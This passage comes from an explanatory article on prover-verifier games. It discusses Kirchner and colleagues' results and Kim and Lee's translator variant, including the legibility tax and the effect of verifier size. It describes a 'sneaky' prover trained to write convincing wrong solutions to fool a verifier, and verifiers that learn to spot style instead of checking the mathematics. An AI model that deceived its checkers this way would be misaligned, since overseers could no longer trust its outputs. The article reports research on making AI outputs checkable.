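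The training therefore kept solutions about as clear as the human-style text it started from, while the prover became considerably better at mathematics. This is still a success for using a model as a stand-in, because the reward didn't use any human judgements of clarity.

The size of the verifier made a large difference:

| Verifier's computing power in pretraining, relative to the prover's | Result |
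|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Unstable training, a weak prover and poor legibility |
| 1/1,000 to about 1/60 | Stable training, and a verifier that became harder to fool |
| Equal | A strong prover, but poor legibility and a verifier that became no harder to fool |

With the smallest verifier, the prover answered the question about Shawna's father with several sentences on "useful notations" and a total of 385 dollars. A verifier that can't follow the subject at all has no basis for preferring a clear solution. With a verifier as capable as the prover, which is less like a hurried person, the solutions were also hard to follow. This fits the idea that a good stand-in needs suitable weaknesses, but there are other explanations. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself, and they can't rule out poorly chosen training settings.

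Some of the human evidence is also weaker than that from the main test. A pilot study with 10 people produced both the results for the equal-sized verifier and the finding that people caught fewer of the sneaky prover's errors in later rounds. Participants saw solutions from successive rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue could have changed their accuracy.

### The price in correct answers

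OpenAI reports that the helpful prover kept only half of the improvement from rewarding correct answers alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the prover solved about 60 per cent of problems in the original results, compared with 80 per cent for the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax.

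Kim and Lee ran a similar version of the game with much smaller models, a prover with 7 billion parameters and a verifier with 1.5 billion. They also tried Kirchner and colleagues' suggestion for avoiding the tax. One model solves the problem without having to make the solution clear. A second, the translator, rewrites the solution so that the verifier can check it, and loses reward if it changes the answer.

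| Model | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6 |
| Trained only for correct answers | 57.0 |
| Prover–verifier game | 22.3 |
| Solver with translator | 56.9 |

The ordinary game kept only about a quarter of the improvement here, a larger loss than in the original. But the models were weaker and much closer in size. Kim and Lee also suggest that the prover may have done worse because it could not reason before writing its solution.

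The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8 per cent of the time and so avoided nearly all of the loss. Its reward depends on keeping the answer and on the verifier's score, but not on keeping the solver's reasoning, so its steps may differ from the solver's. Kim and Lee's results confirm that the original game causes this loss. They found the translator's solutions shorter and better structured but did not test them with people, so it remains unknown whether people can check them any better.

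### Partners and opponents

The prover's solutions stayed readable, whereas the speaker in the scene game lost 9 points with people even under a KL penalty. A likely explanation is that the scene game's listener was the speaker's partner, so both gained if "Mike has a hat" came to mean something extra to them. Both generators started from human text and had a penalty for moving away from it, so these features can't explain the difference.

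In the prover–verifier game, a private signal would not last. Suppose the helpful prover ended every correct solution with the same phrase, and the verifier learned to trust it. The sneaky prover could then add the phrase to wrong solutions, and the next verifier would learn to ignore it. To keep its advantage, the helpful prover has to rely on something harder to imitate in a wrong solution, such as steps the verifier can check.

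Kirchner and colleagues' other experiments partly support this explanation. In one, the reward put the assigned role first and gave a fixed penalty to any solution that didn't suit it. The two roles developed different styles, which a very small classifier could easily tell apart throughout training. A verifier can score well on such data by recognising the style instead of checking the mathematics, and these verifiers did not become steadily harder to fool. With the main reward, the classifier separated the roles almost perfectly at the end of the first round but did little better than chance in the last.

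In another version, the prover had no roles and was rewarded only for convincing the verifier. Each new verifier still learned from the previous prover's mistakes and generally became harder to fool, but people's accuracy did not change significantly. This suggests that retraining the verifier is not enough to improve people's accuracy, although the result comes from the flawed pilot.

An opponent isn't always necessary. Wright and Suhr trained a speaker without one, rewarding it for getting a model to point at the right object, and people understood its descriptions much better after training. Human trials of GenPPN and UniPPN also suggested an improvement, though less conclusively. In all these cases, the text had to lead to a particular object or booking to succeed, and the generator began with language that people could mostly understand. The KL-penalised speaker in the scene game had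 those advantages too, so they don't guarantee that people will benefit.

In the prover–verifier game, a program can check the final answer to a mathematics problem, so every wrong but convincing solution comes with a label for training the next verifier. A booking system has no such labels for sentences that its module interprets correctly but callers would misunderstand.
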